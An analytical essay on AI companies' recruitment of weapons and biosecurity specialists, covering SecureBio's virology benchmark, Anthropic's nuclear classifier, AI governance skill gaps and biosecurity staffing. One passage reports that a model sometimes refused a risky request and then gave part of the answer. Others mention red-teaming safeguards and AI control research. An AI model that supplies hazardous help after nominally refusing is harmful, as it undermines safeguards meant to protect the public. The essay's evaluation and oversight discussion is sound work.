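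The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas such prompts are rare in real conversations. The test included too few harmless prompts to rule out false alarms among millions of ordinary users. Once Anthropic deployed the classifier, it did raise some false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them.

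No nuclear specialist had to leave government for this, and one list now helps to monitor far more conversations than a team of experts could read. But the arrangement depends on good relations between the company and the government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses. By July Anthropic was advertising for a nuclear analyst of its own. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the advertisement, but it shows a risk in relying on government experts.

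### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-documented product of this work is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading AI companies, describes its support for the test in *Latest from the FMF*. The test measures whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as an experiment that has failed for no obvious reason. Biosecurity specialists had long found the difficulty of such problems reassuring, arguing that someone could read every textbook and still lack the know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues.

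SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team tried to turn that know-how into questions. The team recruited virologists by email and at their professional society's annual meeting, and required at least a year of graduate-level research, though the average was nearly six years. The 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed and edited them without knowing who had written them. The team then discarded any question a non-expert could answer by searching the web, which left 322, of which 221 included an image. It also excluded general biology and the most hazardous virology.

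To see how people would do, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in areas where they had declared themselves expert.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| Best teams of experts | About 40% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version, April 2026 | 52.0% |

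o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on the same questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, but nobody had a test that could show this until a year later. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

The experts knew more than their score of 22% suggests. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that a question often has about ten possible answers, of which one to five are right, and that test-takers must find all the right ones to get the mark. A virologist who judges each of ten statements correctly 86% of the time has about a 22% chance of getting all ten right. A score of 52% requires about 94% accuracy on each statement. This calculation is rough because real questions vary and mistakes tend to cluster, but the gap in knowledge is probably narrower than the gap in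 scores.

SecureBio's explanation for the gap is that the answer key records a consensus among several virologists, which one virologist often misses. A model trained on the whole field's papers, forums and patents is better placed to find it. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the experts who wrote it may have been wrong on those questions.

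Developers now use the test to assess their models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the test's 101 text-only questions and finds that a model built for programming performs about as well as the human experts. But a high score does not mean that a novice with a chatbot could grow a virus. The test involves no laboratory work, and it covers techniques that researchers use every day for harmless purposes. The Star mentions a study, backed by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn some laboratory skills but were not especially useful for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus. SecureBio's result removes one reason for confidence, that AI would never acquire practical know-how, but other reasons remain.

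Years of work in biosecurity evidently do not guarantee good advice about AI. Moulange still meets biosecurity experts at conferences who call this know-how a permanent barrier and have never heard of the test.

### How long will companies need expert judges?

SecureBio wrote its test by asking experts what they knew and having other experts check it. Donoughe argues that this method stops working once models know more than the people who write the questions, because the experts can no longer supply reliable answers. If every model scores above every human, comparing them with humans also provides no further information.

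Written tests have largely reached that point. On SecureBio's companion test about dangerous human pathogens, the median expert scores below 31%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models, with the top five within one percentage point of each other. SecureBio has tried to stay ahead with World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions so specialised that experts score under 15%, but GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. In another set of tests, which require an AI agent to carry out technical steps, biologists with doctorates averaged 24%, and the best models matched or beat them.

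Donoughe's remedy is to set tasks that humans can't do but can check. For example, a model might predict the result of an experiment that nobody has yet run, which can then be run to test the prediction. Biologists are still needed to choose an informative experiment and perform it properly. He accepts that this won't work for new theories or judgements about where research should go, because their value may take years to become clear. He also thinks scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other, and how hard it is to write down what they know. He thinks AI might soon do almost all the thinking that scientists now do, and he takes no pleasure in the prospect.

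Judging what a model did in a conversation is a different skill from knowing more virology than it does, and SecureBio still used people for this judgement when it assessed GPT-5.5. Three biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours talking to the model. They found that it usually steered risky requests towards general advice, which would do little for a novice but might help an experienced scientist choose a direction. In both the conversations and the automated tests, the model sometimes declined a request and then supplied part of the answer, so counting only refusals would have marked those replies as safe.

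Donoughe's essay contains another reason to keep human judges for a while. A model may achieve more or less when a scientist uses it than it does in an automated test, so he wants researchers to study scientists and models working together. Such studies require people who understand how laboratories work and can tell when a chatbot's advice changed the outcome.

The work of deciding which questions a model should answer will last longer than the work of writing exams for it. SecureBio has a separate test of 542 prompts, which experts divided into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. Knowledge of virology can't fully settle that division, because it also depends on how much risk is worth accepting to help legitimate research. A more knowledgeable model could describe the consequences of an answer better than any expert, but people would still have to decide which consequences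 they will tolerate.

That argument for hiring virologists is weaker than it may appear, because a company's biologist has no better claim than a health ministry or a parliament to decide how much risk the public should bear. Companies may also need fewer specialists for routine cases as classifiers take over the sorting. Their 2026 job advertisements suggest that they don't expect this soon, but hiring specialists today doesn't commit a company to employing the same number in three years.

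### Who can see the results?

Relman tested a chatbot for an AI company and was alarmed by its answers. He thought the safeguards added afterwards were insufficient. He signed a confidentiality agreement and cannot name the company, so outsiders cannot check whether he was right or whether the company had a good reply.

Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that companies are building private arms control systems that are accountable to no one else. Treaty inspectors report to governments, while a company's specialists report to managers who can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW has 193 member states and wants to work with AI companies, but it cannot require them to submit test results. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. The company reasoned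 that such commitments do little good if competitors don't match them, and Sofi thinks competitive pressure could also weaken the work of its weapons specialists.

Sofi calls these employees the equivalent of international verification officers. That seems wrong, because a verification officer checks what someone else has declared, whereas a company's specialist helps to write the declaration. The comparison does, however, show that an independent check is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* makes a similar complaint, that the companies building a dangerous capability also decide how to contain it.

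Publishing more reports may not be enough. Epoch AI, a research group, found that benchmarks (tests with standard questions) are the only biological risk evaluations whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because they can usually examine example questions. For the other evaluations, companies reveal too little about what they measured. Sofi adds that companies say much less about chemical and radiological weapons than about pandemics, although attackers might find those weapons easier to obtain.

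The companies reply that outsiders already see a good deal. OpenAI says it publishes detailed assessments and lets external groups test models before release, which helps validate its own findings. Anthropic points to its work with the NNSA and has promised to share the classifier method with other developers. Its revised safety policy also provides for regular risk reports and outside expert review of high-risk cases. Both companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a full account of which dangerous questions a model answered would help an attacker. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum had independent safety and security experts review the findings of a laboratory study it funded before they were published.

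SecureBio's work supports part of this reply. It has published its results on GPT-5.5, including unflattering ones, and runs a public dashboard with scores for models from nine companies over more than three years (SecureBio). But it had access to the unreleased model for only eight days, and did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. An industry body also helped fund its virology test. The best outside evidence therefore depends on the companies' cooperation, although none of this shows bias and the published scores hardly favour the companies.

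Sofi also claims that nobody in government has comparable technical depth, which overlooks the biologists at the UK's AI Security Institute. The claim is closer to the truth in Washington, where The Star reports that several leading biosecurity experts, including the senior scientist on the National Security Council, left the executive branch in 2025 and were not replaced. A disclosure rule would achieve little if the officials who received the results could not interpret them.

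To reconcile openness with secrecy, specialists at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 suggested that developers and researchers publish their general findings and send the sensitive details through protected channels to selected people (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, 2026). Sofi would make this compulsory for CBRN tests and have an external body with the relevant expertise receive the sensitive details. California and the European Union already require developers to publish their risk frameworks, and New York will from 2027, but Sofi finds that none of these laws specifically covers the weapons tests that the new specialists are designing.

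## Which skills does AI governance lack, and did the newcomers supply them?

An employer may advertise for a weapons specialist even if the work wouldn't suffer without one, for example to reassure regulators or keep up with a rival. If these specialists are needed, posts should stay empty or go to people less qualified than the employer wanted, and someone should be using the work the specialists produce. Their knowledge should also take an AI specialist more than a few months to learn, because otherwise a company could train its existing staff.

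Unfilled posts can be a misleading guide to which skills are scarce. In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI Act, had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the problem to the employer's terms as much as to any shortage. Recent vacancies paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could employ only EU citizens and felt pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of most nationalities for many technical roles, had around 250 staff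 by then. The EU office struggled to recruit people with technical knowledge of AI, and no one quoted in the article mentioned weapons.

Posts can also stay unfilled while capable people are trying to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as policy, law and operations described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

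### What employers say they lack

Later writing on AI safety careers repeatedly cites a survey in which 25 leaders rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement among the skills most worth recruiting. The survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, was of people attending a meeting of decision-makers in effective altruism, a movement that funds AI safety alongside global health and animal welfare. They rated from 1 to 7 how valuable each skill would be to recruit "across the EA movement" over five years, not how valuable it would be to AI governance employers. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and philosophical training came last with 3.0.

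The same people thought that about 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI, so they were probably thinking mostly of other work. The organisers had chosen attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind, and had invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising, which may have raised the score for media skills.

A survey the following year addressed the question more directly. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations working on the safety of advanced AI. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. The summary doesn't mention weapons, inspections or licensing. It describes one to three years of general policy experience as "plenty" for an AI policy role, but it appeared in a newsletter for job hunters, which was some reason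 to make the bar sound low.

Several of the 38 also thought that a short course or fellowship could teach a capable person enough about AI for most non-technical posts. If they are right, an arms control specialist could learn the AI side of a policy job within months, though no similar course could give an AI researcher ten years' experience of negotiating inspections.

MATS, a research training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. For governance jobs, the main gap they described was knowledge of policy combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what legal mechanisms a regulator could use. Interviewees thought people had to learn much of this on the job, including how to judge political timing and work with opponents. But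 only a minority of the interviews covered governance, and MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions.

Job advertisements give a larger sample but less detail. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skills attached to three years of AI safety and security vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. Research appeared in 43% of the vacancies, policy in 24% and information security in 19%. Among the AI companies' postings, nearly half included information security and only 14% included policy. Policy skills appeared in about three-quarters of postings from public institutions other than the UK's AI Security Institute.

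The job board sorts its listings into twelve broad categories, none of them for weapons, licensing or inspection. A job for a chemical weapons specialist at Anthropic might be counted under policy, research or both. These figures therefore can't show whether demand for specialists in these fields is high or low.

In late April 2026, Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* collected everything available on hiring in the field and found "close to zero" public information about what policy and governance organisations need. Some unpublished data pointed to a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. At least a few governance fellowships had accepted fewer people than they had room for, although most programmes had plenty of applicants. Zurek thinks this might mean too few applicants met the basic requirements.

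Other employers and campaigners describe shortages closer to their own work. Participants in the roundtables behind CSET's *Government as an Employer of AI Talent* thought the US government needed programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understood AI, as well as engineers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the most current expertise is mostly outside government and that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, so it recommends arrangements for bringing them in quickly during a crisis. Neither document identifies experience with weapons as the skill in short supply.

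BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* bases its case for more communications work on conversations with about 30 people, mainly in Britain. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, agrees. In a July 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the answer.

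### Where the older fields' skills appear

People who work on verification do ask for the older fields' knowledge, but they often describe it in other terms. *AI governance and strategy*, an early list of gaps, listed a need for people to help design standards for monitoring computing power and ways to verify and enforce them. It described the qualification as experience of thinking about regulations and complex systems. For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) interviewed a small number of employers and gave AI hardware, information security and the Chinese AI industry as examples of useful expertise. Clarke's list of technical questions included whether anyone could build tamper-proof monitoring of AI training.

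The clearest request for arms control experience came from a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes AI verification as a field that is still tiny and short of people and money. The post asks for ten kinds of engineer, scientist or independent hacker, from cryptographers to specialists in high-frequency trading hardware. Further down, it asks for arms control and treaty verification veterans, diplomats and people who know the Chinese AI industry. Its author wants former inspectors involved but evidently expects engineers to do most of the building.

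The table compares these statements, and the job advertisements that name weapons experience, with what the newcomers have done so far.

| Skill | Is the demand documented? | Did the movement meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN judgement | Yes, in company and government job advertisements | Partly; companies seldom say whom they hired |
| Inspection design | Yes, but by a very small field | Partly; most of the designers came from elsewhere |
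| Licensing | Not in the surveys; the 2026 disputes suggest a need | For chips, officials already in post did most of it; for AI models, no |
| Treaty negotiation | Barely; the Berkeley workshop wanted diplomats | Little sign of it; researchers have mostly consulted negotiators |
| Government experience | Yes, by 80,000 Hours and MATS | Partly; people from other agencies could also supply it |
| Machine learning | Yes, by the EU AI Office and the Berkeley workshop | No |
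| Communications | Yes, by BlueDot and Rethink Priorities | No evidence that it did |

CBRN judgement is the skill most likely to be a real need. Companies ask for many years of experience, their release decisions depend partly on the results of this work, and an engineer can't become a virologist in a few months. But employers vary in how strictly they require it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised for a scientist to define the capabilities that would signal a higher chemical or biological risk. The advertisement, *Research Scientist*, listed a background in biology, chemistry or machine learning, and a strong record in biosecurity or AI governance. A machine learning researcher from an AI policy institute could have met both criteria. The advertisement also listed a working knowledge of microbiology or virology, but encouraged people who met only some of the criteria to apply.

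Inspection design is harder to judge, because nobody can use an inspection plan until governments agree to be inspected. People who weighed access against secrecy in earlier negotiations may still know something that engineers don't. War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance in AI may expose valuable information. It also says that limiting this exposure leaves doubts, which a treaty's domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. A better sensor might therefore make an agreement harder to reach. But since outsiders have produced most of the verification proposals so far, AI governance probably needs to consult a few veterans more than it needs to employ many.

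Nobody in the surveys asked for licensing experience. The evidence that AI governance needs it comes from 2026, when the Commerce Department might have avoided the nationality problem in its order to Anthropic by making better use of licensing expertise. But that expertise would have had to come from inside the department, so hiring former officials elsewhere in AI governance would not have supplied it.

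### Do employers want weapons knowledge or government experience?

A sceptic could argue from the surveys that employers want people who understand government, and that whether they learned this in a weapons office is incidental. The evidence for this is fairly good, since 80,000 Hours and MATS both report a shortage of policy experience and neither names a weapons skill.

Even a team devoted to chemical and biological risks may put other skills ahead of biosecurity expertise. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute advertised for someone to plan and run its chem-bio team's research programmes. The advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, required a record of managing technical programmes and enough fluency in AI to talk constantly with researchers. It listed biosecurity among the things strong candidates "may also have". The manager would also handle technical work with the defence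 ministry and the public health agency, so knowing how government departments operate would help.

The surveys, though, are poorly suited to detecting demand for a rare skill. If four or five employers badly need a chemical weapons expert, a general question about hiring put to 38 organisations will probably produce answers about managers and policy staff. Job advertisements are better evidence. Anthropic aimed its chemical weapons post at people with far more specialised experience than one to three years in a legislator's office would provide. The UK programme manager would work beside researchers who study chemistry and biology, so that advertisement shows that the team needs managers as well as scientists.

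People with weapons knowledge often also have government experience. A former licensing official, for example, knows both the control list and how four departments argue over it. GovAI took on Rebecca Hersman, who understood weapons of mass destruction and had run a large Pentagon agency, but no public document shows which mattered more to GovAI. Its *Research Fellow* advertisement lists AI and biosecurity, and international governance, among many research areas, and asks only for substantial research experience in a relevant one.

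A third possibility is that some employers partly value the security clearance. The UK institute's research scientist role required the highest common level of British vetting, which is largely restricted to UK nationals, and its advertisement for a programme manager listed an existing clearance as an advantage. People from defence and nuclear agencies often have clearance already, which could make them quicker to hire but wouldn't make their knowledge more relevant.

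Ordinary policy posts probably don't require a background in arms control or biosecurity. People who have regulated medicines or aircraft also know how agencies write rules and why departments block each other, and they far outnumber former weapons inspectors. Specialist knowledge matters much more in posts that involve judging a model's answers about pathogens or explosives, because a general official is no better than a software engineer at telling whether an answer is dangerous.

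### Have the newcomers changed what AI policy is about?

Critics might worry more about the priorities these specialists bring with them than about whether they are useful. Someone who has spent twenty years on biological weapons may look for biological weapons first, and a former export control official may see AI mainly as a contest with China. If enough of them work on AI, policy could lean towards weapons misuse and state rivalry, and neglect discrimination, harm to children or the loss of human control over AI.

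Some of the evidence fits this. When the Federation of American Scientists accepted funding from an AI organisation, it mostly studied AI's effect on existing areas of security. The first company safety frameworks featured biological or CBRN weapons prominently but had no comparable category for discrimination. According to the CeSIA essay, a recent G7 ministerial declaration included cyber threats and CBRN weapons but not loss of control.

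The timing suggests that concern about weapons led Anthropic and OpenAI to recruit specialists more than the other way round. The frameworks they published in 2023 already emphasized weapons, while most of their known advertisements for weapons specialists date from 2026. Outside specialists may still have influenced the 2023 texts as unnamed advisers.

The focus on state rivalry has a similar history. The analysts behind the 2022 chip controls were already concerned about China when they began working on export licensing, and there is little sign that they got this concern from career licensing officials.

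Biological misuse may also get attention because it is easier to work on. Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher who came to the UK institute from Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist, explained why in *Reflections on AISI* when he announced his departure in 2026. He writes that developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model for biology and have put defences in place, so the institute can attack those defences and report what fails. But people disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible at all. When the institute began work on controlling AI systems that might resist their developers, no company had defences it could test, so researchers had to simulate both sides. A testing body could therefore lean towards biology even if it employed no former weapons specialists.

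The institute has worked on more than weapons, and part of Irving's work there was on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also recalls meetings where experts in machine learning, the civil service, law and policy planned how the government should deal with AI. Within days of arriving, he was helping get the technical details right in the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit. Governments were evidently using advice from AI researchers as well as from people with a security background.

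Public debate focuses on weapons even less. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and found the word "cyber" in 518 of them, or 34%. Only 32, about 2%, discussed biological risk, and one mentioned "takeover". The main AI concern at the last G7 was child safety. The essay uses these figures to argue that catastrophic risks get too little attention, which is nearly the opposite of the critics' worry. A word search can miss submissions that describe the same dangers in other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall pattern.

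These figures are a weaker reply than they appear, because the newcomers mostly don't work for the organisations that write to the UN. They work in company safety teams, security think tanks and government testing bodies, where a small group could have much more influence. A better test would compare what one of these organisations worked on before and after it hired weapons specialists, and check whether the new projects replaced others or came with extra money. A new grant funded the Federation of American Scientists' project, at least.

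National security professionals also vary more in outlook than the critics' argument assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 of them in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. Most did not simply favour racing China. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. One respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development. The survey covers people in national security generally, few of whom have moved into AI governance, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. Many respondents said they had revised their predictions about AI in the previous few months, and the survey preceded a series of cybersecurity incidents in which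 developers lost control of advanced models.

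## Did the movement drain biosecurity?

Some biosecurity funders think that AI has drawn too many potential workers away from worst-case biosecurity, a field that has perhaps 100 to 160 full-time staff and can't easily spare ten. The White House also lost nearly all its biosecurity staff in 2025, but for political reasons, so including those departures would overstate AI's effect.

### The case that too many people chose AI

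Tyler John, a philosopher who has worked as a grantmaker, suspects that too many people who worry about global catastrophes have moved into AI and that too few work on biology. He thinks the incentives are bad, because experience with the new technology helps a career and AI work has higher status. He also mentions the money and how interesting and fast-moving AI is, and admits that such things have influenced his own choices. People in biosecurity tell him that they have a clear plan and funding, but lack entrepreneurial people who can take on a large project and run it alone. He would send the next three to five such people who are undecided into biosecurity.

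Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie's who works on AI, gave similar advice in October 2025. She thought a number of generalists, people who are good at operations, writing and analysis, should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She gave this advice even though she puts the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future at roughly 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology.

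The relative size of the two fields doesn't by itself support Cotra's advice. By the available counts, about seven people work on AI safety for each one in worst-case biosecurity, but the midpoints of her estimates make the AI risk about twelve times as large. Even with the lower count of 100 biosecurity staff, the staff ratio would be only eleven to one. Her advice therefore also depends on her claim that biosecurity has plenty of straightforward work that could remove a large part of the risk, while such work is much harder to find in AI. She says that biosecurity is not her area and that she relies partly on Snyder-Beattie for her estimate of the biological risk.

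Coefficient Giving also has a capacity-building team, which pays for programmes that bring people into a field. Abbey, a team member, wrote that it now thinks biosecurity is probably neglected relative to AI safety "on the margin". This means one more person or grant would probably do more good in biosecurity, even if AI is the larger problem overall. The team credits such programmes with much of the recent progress in AI safety, but Abbey knew of only one devoted entirely to biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub.

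Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that people in effective altruism crowd towards whatever seems most important, "a bit like five-year-olds herding to a soccer ball". He thinks some of them end up in AI careers that achieve little, because they forget to ask whether they can make progress there. When the interviewer asked whether he might be biased towards his own area, he said it was possible.

These four people belong to one small community, and three have worked for the same funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a health ministry, a university and a defence laboratory would be. None of them counts departures or names anyone who left a biosecurity post for AI. They object to how people who worry about catastrophes divide themselves between biosecurity and AI, and they could do so even if no biosecurity specialist had ever changed jobs. The imbalance also predates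 2022, since nearly everyone at Snyder-Beattie's old institute in Oxford was already working on AI when he chose biology.

Someone also objected to John that people choose AI mainly because there are few good ways into worst-case biosecurity. Specialists had long been reluctant to recruit openly because they feared that talk of the worst possible pathogens would give attackers ideas. John agreed that the failure to train recruits and publicise the problem was probably the biggest cause. A member of Snyder-Beattie's team now also thinks that the field, including themselves, was too cautious about recruiting openly. If John and the team member are right, some of the people who went into AI would not have reached biosecurity anyway.

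### Work that nobody is doing

Snyder-Beattie's team has a four-pillar plan to keep people alive and essential services running through an outbreak of any pathogen, including a new one, until researchers can produce medicines against it.

One pillar is protective equipment, above all the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask. It keeps out about 99% of particles, needs no new filters for six months and lasts 20 years in storage. If two people both wear masks without outlet valves, each mask cuts the particles passing between them a hundredfold, for a combined ten-thousandfold reduction. Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price down to $10. At that price, he told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, donors could spend $300 million on 30 million masks for people who must go out to work in a crisis. Someone would still have to settle the design, find manufacturers and plan how to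 deliver a mask to every worker at a power station or water plant.

People have to take their masks off eventually, so the plan also covers cleaner indoor air. Households might improvise filters, and buildings might use vapour from propylene glycol, the liquid in theatrical fog machines, to damage airborne pathogens. Industry already makes a lot of propylene glycol, but nobody has worked out in detail how to distribute it in an emergency.

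Early detection means looking for genetic material from any pathogen, for example in sewage, instead of testing for a list of known ones. It matters most for a disease that spreads long before it makes people seriously ill, such as HIV, which circulated for decades before doctors identified it. The last pillar is medical countermeasures, which here means the ability to develop drugs and vaccines quickly against a new threat.

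The table gives Snyder-Beattie's figures for August 2025 and the skills he was looking for.

| Work | People on it | Skills wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | About 3 full-time | Manufacturing, product design, communications, logistics |
| Glycol vapour | None full-time | Planning supply and distribution |
| Improvised air filtration | None full-time | Hands-on engineering, running a team |
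| Early detection | 10 to 12 | Bioinformatics, laboratory work, logistics, government affairs |
| Medical countermeasures | One researcher at the funder, for part of her time | Biomedical knowledge |

These are one funder's estimates of work on the worst cases. Many thousands of people make masks and vaccines for ordinary purposes, and some of what they learn would help, but the full-time figures add up to about 15 people. In 2026 the organisers of a new biodefence fellowship estimated that possibly fewer than 30 people were working across all four pillars.

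The zeros in the table are poor evidence of drain, because the jobs had never existed and so no one could have left them. The plan was new in 2025. Part-time researchers had made the first calculations about glycol, and the team had not yet decided whether to commit heavily to masks. Snyder-Beattie also said that most of his budget was still going to prevention, such as better screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. This choice by the largest funder in a small field explains part of the gap, whether or not any specialists left for AI.

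### Could people who test AI models do this work?

A virologist hired to write test questions for a chatbot might have been little use to a team designing a mask, in which case that team loses nothing by her hiring. Snyder-Beattie says that people without a background in biology can contribute to much of his plan, and asks for mechanical engineers, organisers and people who have run companies. John says much the same about the project leaders he thinks biosecurity lacks.

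The other pillars depend more on the skills that AI companies hire for. Early detection needs people who can analyse genetic sequences and work in a laboratory, and medical countermeasures need people who know the biology. SecureBio tests AI models and also samples sewage at 31 sites in 19 American cities. Its two groups could want some of the same scientists, although scientists who move to AI testing can return more easily because both groups share an employer.

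The closest thing to a documented loss is Jasper Götting's move from ultraviolet air disinfection to SecureBio's virology test for AI. Work on cleaner air was already short of people when he left. But he could bring knowledge of pathogens to the testing, and there is no public record of whether anyone took over his earlier work.

The interim chief executive of the mask project moved in the opposite direction. She studied mechanical engineering, went into AI safety and briefly ran METR, a group that evaluates AI models, before she turned to masks. Snyder-Beattie was looking for people like her, engineers with experience of running an organisation.

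Some of the neglected work involves testing models. In 2026 a member of Snyder-Beattie's team published a list of ten projects that needed leaders. One would have a permanent team keep trying to get past the safeguards at AI companies and DNA suppliers, which almost nobody does full-time. Another would show politicians what a current model can do for someone trying to design a pathogen. Professional model testers could start on either project quickly. Most of the other eight need people with other skills, for example to design cheap sensors, enlarge food stockpiles or test instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room.

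The two fields probably compete most for managers and founders. John thinks the AI field mainly lacks more specialised skills, such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy, but AI safety organisations are also short of chiefs of staff. Losing managers and founders to AI could hurt biosecurity badly, but most of them are not biologists or weapons specialists.

### What concern about AI brought to biosecurity

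Biosecurity has also gained money from the same concern. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for biosecurity projects, with a deadline of 11 May, and expected to grant more than $100 million that year. It wanted to spend more, and faster, because progress in AI and biotechnology had made the problem more urgent. One danger it named was that AI could help people make biological weapons.

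The whole sum would come to about $625,000 for each of the 160 people in the 2026 count. Some of it will pay for equipment and for researchers outside that count, but a lack of grants probably isn't forcing good candidates for worst-case biosecurity work into AI.

Some of the new money is for the neglected pillars. Coefficient Giving especially wants cheap ways to protect people's lungs and disinfect air on a large scale, and tools to check that they work. It has already supported ProEquip, which is working on a mask stockpile for essential workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps and glycol vapour. The situation has therefore improved since Snyder-Beattie's interview, though neither the call for proposals nor the list of grants includes staff numbers.

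Training programmes founded for AI safety have begun to take people who want to work on biology. MATS now offers projects on emergency exercises, improvised protective equipment and clean rooms in homes. MATS lists the mentors as Aman Patel and Adin Richards, two of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity staff. SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors, has added a biosecurity track. The Cambridge Biosecurity Hub runs ERA's programme on AI and biology. An organiser at the hub told Abbey that they had done this work part-time for two or three years and full-time for about five months.

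Few of these programmes publish how many people they train. The biodefence fellowship that opened for applications in 2026 planned to take at least 20 people, an eighth of the worst-case field. If half of them stayed, the field would gain ten people, or about 6%, enough to replace the same number of specialists who left for AI. Nobody knows yet how many will stay, and beginners can't immediately replace people with ten years' experience.

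Many of the recruits may also end up working on AI. Abbey found a handful of programmes on AI and biology but little teaching about the four pillars. Testing AI models counts as biosecurity by Snyder-Beattie's definition, so a headcount would show growth even if every new recruit only tested models.

John's most serious complaint is that most people who work on worst-case biology are trying to control access to dangerous materials or testing models, rather than working on masks, clean air and similar defences, which he thinks are the most likely to work. He expects access controls to fail. He thinks the tests will mostly frighten politicians, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are free to download. If he is right, the field could double in size without making people much safer.

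Snyder-Beattie is less pessimistic about prevention, which he calls "Plan A". Screening DNA orders could still stop an attacker who has a chatbot's instructions but needs physical material, and testing AI models helps show how urgent such screening is. Preventing an attack would also spare people from wearing masks for months. Both men want more people to work on physical defences, but that doesn't mean biosecurity has lost the people who test models.

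### The White House losses

The American government lost more biosecurity staff than are documented to have left the field for AI. As many as 30 people at the White House were working on biological security by the end of the Biden administration, according to an August 2026 Washington Post article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned to office. Three former officials, speaking anonymously, said that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

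Part of the team belonged to the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created after COVID-19. Its former deputy head wrote in Think Global Health that it had grown to more than 20 experts, but NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 staff in 2024. The deputy head wrote that the new administration inherited six of the experts and that all six were gone by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July, leaving both offices empty.

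More than half of the pandemic office's staff had therefore left before the new administration had much time to make cuts. Such departures are fairly normal, since political appointees leave with their president and officials on loan return to their agencies. The delay of about a year in replacing them was less normal. In July 2026 the administration put Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, in charge of the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu returned to the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both were experienced but that two people were far too few.

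In the meantime the White House relied on temporary help. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little knowledge of the subject, and an Air Force doctor.

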